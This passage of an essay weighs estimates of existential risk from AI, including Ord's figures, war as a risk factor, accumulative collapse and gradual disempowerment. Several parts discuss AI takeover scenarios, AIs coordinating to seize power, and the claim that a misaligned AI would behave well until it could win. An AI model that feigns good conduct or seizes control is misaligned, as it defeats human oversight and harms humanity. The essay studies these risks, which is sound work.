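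If there were no chance of great-power war, the AI risk would fall from 10 per cent to 8.5 per cent. War therefore contributes 1.5 percentage points as a risk factor, all of which are already included in the 10 per cent for AI. Adding the two figures to get 11.5 per cent would count the same catastrophes twice.

In this scenario, most of the danger remains even without a war, but the AI figure depends on whether there is one. Ord's separate estimate for AI is compatible with this scenario, so it does not show that AI risk is independent of politics.

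The chance of war in the example is plausible. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of a new great-power war at about one in three over roughly the next 30 years. The two AI percentages have no such support, and the example implicitly assumes that war itself causes the difference between them. If hostility between governments causes both the war and the careless AI development, preventing the war without reducing the hostility would lower the risk by less than 1.5 percentage points.

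### A more detailed estimate of the danger from war

In 2022 the researcher Stephen Clare tried to trace the ways great-power conflict could lead to an existential catastrophe. He put the total risk at about 1 to 2 per cent before 2100 and said this fitted well with Ord's figure.

More than 99 per cent of the risk in Clare's model comes from weapons that nobody has yet invented. He thought it more likely than not that governments would develop some transformative military technology this century. He put the chance that they would use it at 30 to 70 per cent if there were a war, and 5 to 30 per cent if there were not. If they did use it in a war, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.5 to 25 per cent. Other routes added very little risk. For example, he gave only about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the winner of a great-power war would impose its values on the world for ever.

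These ranges are very wide, and Clare expected further research to change some of them by a factor of ten. He named AI as one of several candidates for the new weapon and called its share a key question, but did not estimate it.

His model also leaves out international tension that stops short of war. Clare was unsure how large its effect was or whether it was harmful overall. Tension makes it harder for governments to cooperate and may lead them to rush dangerous weapons into use. But it may also lead them to develop better defences, and countries in a divided world try a wider range of policies, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake.

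For AI this is a serious gap, because two governments can race to build a superintelligence without going to war. Ord's button works differently, because people who knew for certain that the great powers would not fight would have much less reason to race. His 1.7 points should therefore include at least some of the effect of tension. The two estimates look alike partly because Clare's includes fewer of the ways rivalry does harm.

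Clare later accepted that some of his numbers had been too high. He had put the chance of a war before 2100 large enough to cause extinction at 0.1 to 1 per cent, assuming that war sizes follow a power law, a statistical pattern in which enormous wars are rare but not vanishingly rare. Another writer fitted many other distributions to the historical record and got a chance of about 1 in 15.7 trillion per year. Clare conceded that he should have given such alternatives more weight, but thought this answer absurdly low for a world with some 12,000 nuclear warheads and continuing research on biological weapons. His estimate of 1 to 2 per cent came from the separate chain of guesses about new technology, so the concession does not produce a revised total, but it is another reason to treat the estimate with caution.

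### Why Ord keeps the two categories apart

If great-power war matters more than most of the direct risks, the distinction between them may seem unnecessary, and Ord partly agrees. He complained to Wiblin and colleagues that people worried about existential risk would admire someone who worked on asteroids and overlook someone trying to calm relations between the United States and China, even though asteroids pose a far smaller threat. Expressing the risks from asteroids and great-power war in percentage points lets people compare them directly.

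But Ord also called the idea of a risk factor "a dangerous observation". Almost anything good for society might reduce existential risk a little, so people could use the idea to justify whatever they already wanted to do. Effort would then move from neglected problems, where a few people could make a large difference, to a range of popular causes that already have plenty of support. Ord wants people to keep focusing on AI and engineered pandemics as specific problems with specific solutions.

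This is a reason to divide the work in a particular way, and it would hold even if the causes strongly affected one another. Ord also doubts, for separate reasons, that combinations of catastrophes add much to the total risk.

### What does the 1 in 10 cover?

Aird pointed out that Ord never says exactly which disasters count as "unaligned AI". An AI might ignore its operators' wishes and seize power, or try to obey them and make a catastrophic mistake. It might faithfully serve a tyrant, or give humanity what people now say they value, which could turn out to be the wrong thing. Or it might have no goals of its own but unsettle the balance between nuclear powers.

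Ord's chapter mostly describes an AI seizing control, which he finds the most plausible danger. He also mentions a slow slide into an AI-controlled future and deliberate misuse, but calls them "other threats" without saying whether the 1 in 10 includes them. If it doesn't, the total risk from AI is higher than 1 in 10, unless he left them out because he thought them negligible. That would be an odd reason, since his table includes exploding stars at one in a billion. Aird thought all but the last of the five dangers might contribute substantially.

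Ord's explanation in the interview suggests a broad reading. His 20 per cent is the chance that humanity fails to stay in charge of its future once more intelligent machines exist, which would cover both gradual and sudden loss of control. A tyrant with an obedient AI fits less well, because a human would still be in charge. That case might belong with the dystopias in another line of the table. An AI that made nuclear war more likely without taking control would be a risk factor. The figure probably covers more than the classic takeover but less than all the harm AI could do, and it shouldn't be quoted as the probability of either.

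### Is it too high?

In a detailed critique of the book, one reader put the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 2,000, two hundred times lower than Ord's figure. The critic agreed with Ord that an AI able to outperform humans at nearly everything had about an even chance of appearing within a century, but gave only a 10 per cent chance to each of three further steps. The AI would have to be able to take over, have a reason to do so, and then either cause extinction or stay in control permanently:

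0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005.

Ord supports his argument that an AI could gain power by citing Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan, who rose from nothing to control a large share of the world's power. The critic replies that these men were not the greatest minds of their time and mostly took over existing institutions by winning loyalty and inspiring fear, which an AI without a body might find hard. The critic adds that people often settle for what is good enough, and an AI might do the same instead of pursuing one goal without limit. The critic also doubts that an AI's rule would last forever, since its values might change.

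One AI researcher answered that a machine could win people over through a screen, as people were doing during the pandemic. If some other quality matters more for power than intelligence does, a future AI might have more of that too. The researcher also thought it very unlikely that an AI hostile enough to subjugate humanity would later let people go. That reply seems right, and raising only the probability of the critic's last step from 10 to 99 per cent increases the risk almost tenfold, to about 1 in 200.

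The rest of the gap depends on whether one imagines a single AI taking over or many acting together. The same researcher estimated the chance that a single AI would overpower everyone at about 1 per cent. Allowing for many AIs that together sought power and could coordinate to take it raised the estimate to about 8 per cent, close to Ord's. If Yudkowsky's argument about cooperation between AIs is convincing, the second estimate is the better one to use.

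The critic also doubted that the methods of 2020 could lead to general AI without major new ideas. Language models have considerably weakened that objection, but it concerned the one step on which the critic and Ord agreed, so weakening it does little to settle whether a more capable AI would take over.

### What has changed since 2020

When Ord revisited his estimates in February 2024, he gave no new numbers. He said most of the originals were rounded to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while developments in pandemics and AI had been mixed.

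Ord discussed three AI developments. One was the arrival of language models, which he thought had both good and bad effects. Another, which worried him, was the spread of the AI race from a few laboratories to the largest companies on Earth. Microsoft had rushed out a search chatbot that threatened users, and Google had merged its two AI laboratories and pushed them towards faster releases. The third was that governments had begun to pay attention. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, and Britain and the United States had set up institutes to study the most advanced systems.

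Great-power war had also become easier to imagine. In the book, Ord wrote that it seemed "almost unthinkable" in the current decade. By 2024 Russia had invaded Ukraine, and he expected nuclear arsenals to start growing again. In a later podcast interview, he called some of the excitement about AI a fad and some of it snake oil, but thought it might still prove a transformative moment in history.

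In a February 2026 survey, 59 people who work on these dangers, all attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent. The question covered every cause, so the comparable figure from Ord is his 1 in 6. The respondents were more pessimistic than Ord, even though their period was some twenty years shorter.

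The respondents were hardly a neutral sample, because the organisers invited people who already took existential risk seriously. One critic complained that attendees had read memos by prominent figures in the same circle before answering. Some respondents also counted disempowerment even when they did not think it would make the future bad. Ord would not call that an existential catastrophe.

Half of them thought there was at least an even chance that by 2033 AI would be able to do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Ord's definition is more demanding, but his 50 per cent for the whole century looks low by comparison. Raising it to 95 per cent and keeping his 20 per cent for losing control would put the risk from AI alone at 19 per cent, higher than his original total for all existential risks.

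## Could AI do its damage by worsening other crises instead?

Kasirzadeh thinks AI could also destroy civilisation without any machine taking over. In her accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems each do limited harm over years. These harms reinforce one another and weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. None of these systems needs to be superintelligent or to have a plan.

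The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who draws on Kasirzadeh's work, gives financial crises as the standard example of this kind of risk. No single powerful bank causes them. Over several decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. This seemed harmless for a long time because a bank that ran short could borrow from another. But when reserves had fallen far enough across the whole system, a shock that the banks could once have absorbed could bring down many of them together.

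### A collapse in 2040

In her paper, published in its final form in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with an imagined world in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

In this world, AI assistants help run most of daily life, and even mirrors and refrigerators are online. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals hijack household devices to attack power and communication networks, and small private laboratories use AI to make deadlier germs. Both democracies and dictatorships watch their citizens, who have begun to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of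 people control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led one.

Society survives all this until an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Small faults in AI systems worsen in the turmoil and spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

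Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the decisive view in three respects:

| | Decisive view | Accumulative view |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the harm | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems, each causing limited disruption |
| Spread | Fast, through almost every part of society | Along particular links, such as from power grids to markets |
| Development | Immediate escalation in one direction | A slow build-up of harms that reinforce one another |

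Under both views, society loses its ability to correct what is going wrong. A superintelligence removes that ability by gaining power faster than anyone can respond. In the accumulative case, society loses it without anyone taking it, and may recover several times before failing.

### Would the collapse be permanent?

Civilisations have collapsed many times, and humanity has survived each time. Kasirzadeh responds to this objection by arguing that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any past civilisation. A failure in one region can now quickly spread everywhere, as when a local outbreak of Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

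This answers only half of the objection. When the Roman Empire broke up in the west, its eastern half carried on and China was unaffected. A collapse on every continent would be worse, because no intact society would be left to help the others or take their place. But people can recover from a shock that reaches everywhere. Covid-19 reached almost every country without ending civilisation in any of them.

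In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord gave reasons to expect recovery. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, yet civilisation did not collapse even in Europe. Civilisation has also arisen independently more than five times, which would be surprising if it were unlikely to arise again. Wiblin pointed out that there has been only one industrial revolution, so survivors might rebuild farms and cities but fail to industrialise again. Ord said that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9 per cent and others at about 10 per cent, and that there is very little evidence to settle the matter.

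Kasirzadeh therefore still needs to explain what would stop survivors from rebuilding. One possible explanation is Bostrom's worry that they would lack easily accessible coal and oil. Alternatively, society might survive but end up in the kind of permanent dystopia that Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI surveillance makes a lasting, repressive autocracy more likely. Permanence is more plausible under such a regime than after a blackout, because a working government would be trying to keep things as they were.

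### Crises that feed one another

Kasirzadeh's scenario resembles what researchers in other fields call a polycrisis, a set of global crises that worsen one another and do more harm together than they would separately. The theorists Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word in the 1990s, and it became popular after the World Economic Forum's meeting at Davos in January 2023.

Polycrisis researchers explain each crisis as the result of a slow stress and a sudden trigger. They picture a ball in a bowl that rolls back to the bottom after a small knock. A slow stress, such as rising debt or a warming climate, makes the bowl shallower, so a knock that was once harmless can tip the ball out. In the 2008 financial crisis, the stress was a growing trade in obscure investments that tied banks to one another and to overpriced housing, and the trigger was the failure of the bank Lehman Brothers.

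Crises can be linked in several ways. One event may cause two crises, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine did with energy and food. A crisis may also add to stresses elsewhere, as the pandemic did by increasing inequality. The greatest danger comes from feedback loops. For example, economic turmoil may bring to power nationalist leaders who cooperate less with other countries, and the loss of trade makes the turmoil worse.

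Some critics say this is nothing new, since the oil shocks of the 1970s also combined several crises. Defenders of the concept accept the 1970s example but think the world is now much more exposed. World trade in goods, for instance, grew twelvefold in value between 1980 and 2022, before adjusting for inflation.

A polycrisis must seriously harm humanity's prospects, but it does not have to threaten humanity's survival. The oil shocks did such harm, and the world recovered. The concept helps explain how a shock could spread through Kasirzadeh's imagined world, but it gives no general reason to think the damage would be permanent.

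### What present-day AI adds to other dangers

AI is only one of many stresses in the polycrisis literature. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace in more detail how AI roughly like that of 2022 could worsen each of the familiar existential risks.

They think an AI arms race between nuclear powers could make a first strike more likely, especially if AI-assisted hacking gave one side access to the other's secrets. In a pandemic, algorithms that spread false information could make people less willing to accept quarantines and vaccines. AI tools for molecular biology might also help someone design a dangerous germ. Misinformation slows action on climate change too, and training AI uses a lot of energy. They cite an estimate that training one language model released 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, as much as 125 return flights between New York and Beijing, though that is a tiny share of global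 emissions.

The last risk they discuss is unaligned AI itself. Governments or companies racing each other may cut corners on safety, and if they are still doing so when somebody builds an AGI, the result could be catastrophic.

The paper does not estimate how much risk any of these links adds, and it deliberately says little about AI's benefits, though tools that could help design a germ could also help design a vaccine. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen therefore make a good case that present-day AI could raise other existential risks, but they don't show that it raises them on balance.

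The rivalry that worried them has since become more open. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes a close alliance between the US government and a handful of technology companies, which the government considers essential to American military dominance. China is also putting vast resources into AI research, partly for military purposes.

### Ord's doubts about combined catastrophes

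Ord's reason for doubting that combined catastrophes add much to the total risk is a simple calculation. Suppose that two catastrophes each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance of both is

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

Two milder disasters might coincide more often than two severe ones, because each is more common. But if each has a 1 in 10 chance, the chance of both is 1 in 100, which is no higher than the chance of one of the severe catastrophes alone. Wiblin added that people may overrate such stories because each extra detail makes them more vivid, even though it also makes them less likely to come true.

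The multiplication is valid only if the two events are independent, and polycrisis researchers deny that they are. Suppose, using invented figures, that relations between the great powers have a 1 in 10 chance of breaking down. Neither of two crises can happen unless they do, and if they do, each crisis has a 1 in 10 chance. The overall chance of each crisis is still 1 in 100:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

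But the chance of both is now

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 1 in 1,000. This is ten times Ord's figure, even though neither crisis causes the other. If one did make the other more likely, the chance of both could be higher still. It could never exceed 1 in 100 as long as each crisis keeps that overall chance, because two crises cannot happen together more often than one of them happens at all.

Ord had anticipated this reply. He said the argument for combined catastrophes would need "some correlations" between them, and he doubted that the link between climate change and pandemics was strong enough. He added that he might be wrong, since few people had tried to work out the numbers. He also mentioned that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk consider climate change a much greater existential risk than he does, largely because of its indirect effects and the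 chance that civilisation would collapse.

Kasirzadeh could also reply that the harms in her scenario, such as surveillance, disinformation and automation, are already widespread. If five such harms each had an even chance of becoming severe by 2040, there would be a 1 in 32 chance that all five did, even if they were independent. Her argument then depends on how likely a society weakened in this way would be to collapse permanently, which she does not estimate.

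In the same interview, Ord agreed that a stressor matters most when it worsens the largest risks. By his estimates, doubling the existential risk from nuclear war would add only 0.1 percentage points to the total, while raising the risk from unaligned AI by a tenth would add one percentage point. This suggests that the most dangerous item on Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's list is careless racing towards AGI. If Ord's figures are roughly right, present-day AI may do most of its damage as a risk factor by making a later misaligned AI more likely.

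### Losing control without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that falls between the two views. It comes specifically from AI and would be permanent, but no AI seizes power.

Ordinary people have some influence over companies and governments partly because both need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, employers replace their staff first and then their decision-makers. Content made by AI increasingly shapes culture, and governments use AI to run efficient bureaucracies in which citizens have little say. This requires no single breakthrough, because each step follows from existing incentives. *Gradual Disempowerment* presents the result as an existential catastrophe even if no AI is openly hostile. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) follows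 the economic part of the scenario to the point where people without jobs can no longer afford what they need to survive.

Gradual disempowerment explains why the catastrophe would be permanent better than Kasirzadeh's scenario does. Survivors of a collapse can try to rebuild without a powerful opponent, but people who have been gradually disempowered face an AI-run economy and government that still work, and they no longer have the jobs and political power they would need to change them. The catastrophe would be decisive in Ord's sense, and no war or other crisis would have to come first.

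Ord briefly mentions a similar "slow slide into an AI-controlled future". In the chapter of *The Precipice* reprinted in *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, he describes people handing more and more power to AI systems that steer the future towards "inhuman values", and he notes that experts disagree about which threat from AI is greatest. Kulveit and colleagues add an account of why people might keep handing over power even though hardly anyone wants the outcome.

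Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh leaves out resistance, as do Kulveit and colleagues. In their scenarios every reaction makes matters worse, whereas historically people have often organised against changes that harmed them. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

The criticism is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance, though their resistance only leads governments to increase the surveillance. But the criticism's main point is a good one. A slow process gives people more time to notice and fight back than a sudden takeover would, so anyone who predicts a slow catastrophe has to explain why resistance would fail everywhere. Jedlička still thinks the mere expectation of superintelligence could cause severe social conflict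 before anyone builds it.

### Where the two views conflict

The decisive and accumulative hypotheses can both be true, because they describe different routes to an existential catastrophe. Accumulated harms could also lead to a decisive catastrophe. A superintelligence could more easily take over the divided, insecure world of Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario than a well-run one, and governments in that world would be less able to stop anyone from building it.

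The two views conflict over what would make humanity safe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific obstacles might halt progress, governments might ban dangerous research, powerful AIs might have goals that leave people unharmed, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Vredenburgh replies that accumulative risk would remain even if progress stopped tomorrow. Nobody would build a superintelligence, but companies and governments could keep putting existing AI into banks, armies and public services until the whole system became fragile.

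Cappelen and colleagues also suggest using AI accidents to win support for a ban. Vredenburgh thinks this could work against decisive risks but is less promising for accumulative ones. A connected system may absorb every shock until it is close to breaking, as the banks did, so there may be no medium-sized disaster to alarm people in time. Yudkowsky also expects no useful warning, but his reason is that a misaligned AI would behave well until it could win.

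Kasirzadeh recommends combining two kinds of regulation, one for each danger. Against a misaligned superintelligence, she wants central control similar to the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of the most advanced AI, strict rules for developing it and a coordinated emergency response. Against accumulating harms, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses across many banks.

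Sector regulation and a treaty on the most advanced AI could not replace each other. Sector regulators could hardly stop a superintelligence, and they would do nothing about the deadline that Yudkowsky thinks competing developers create. The treaty would not cover the many ordinary systems that cause the harm in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

Monitoring many sectors is also hard. A central bank can test whether a lender would survive a sudden loss because it knows how much money the lender needs. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much disruption a society can take, and Kasirzadeh leaves setting such thresholds to later work. Vredenburgh points out that each new AI system adds very little risk, so a regulator who judged every system separately might approve them all even when their combined effect might justify a halt. Somebody would therefore have to be responsible for the combined risk.

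The two policies could conflict. Enforcing strict limits on advanced AI might require more surveillance and a greater concentration of power, which are both among the harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Easing the rivalry between governments would help with both dangers, since governments would be under less pressure to cut corners on advanced AI and could more easily respond to a crisis together.
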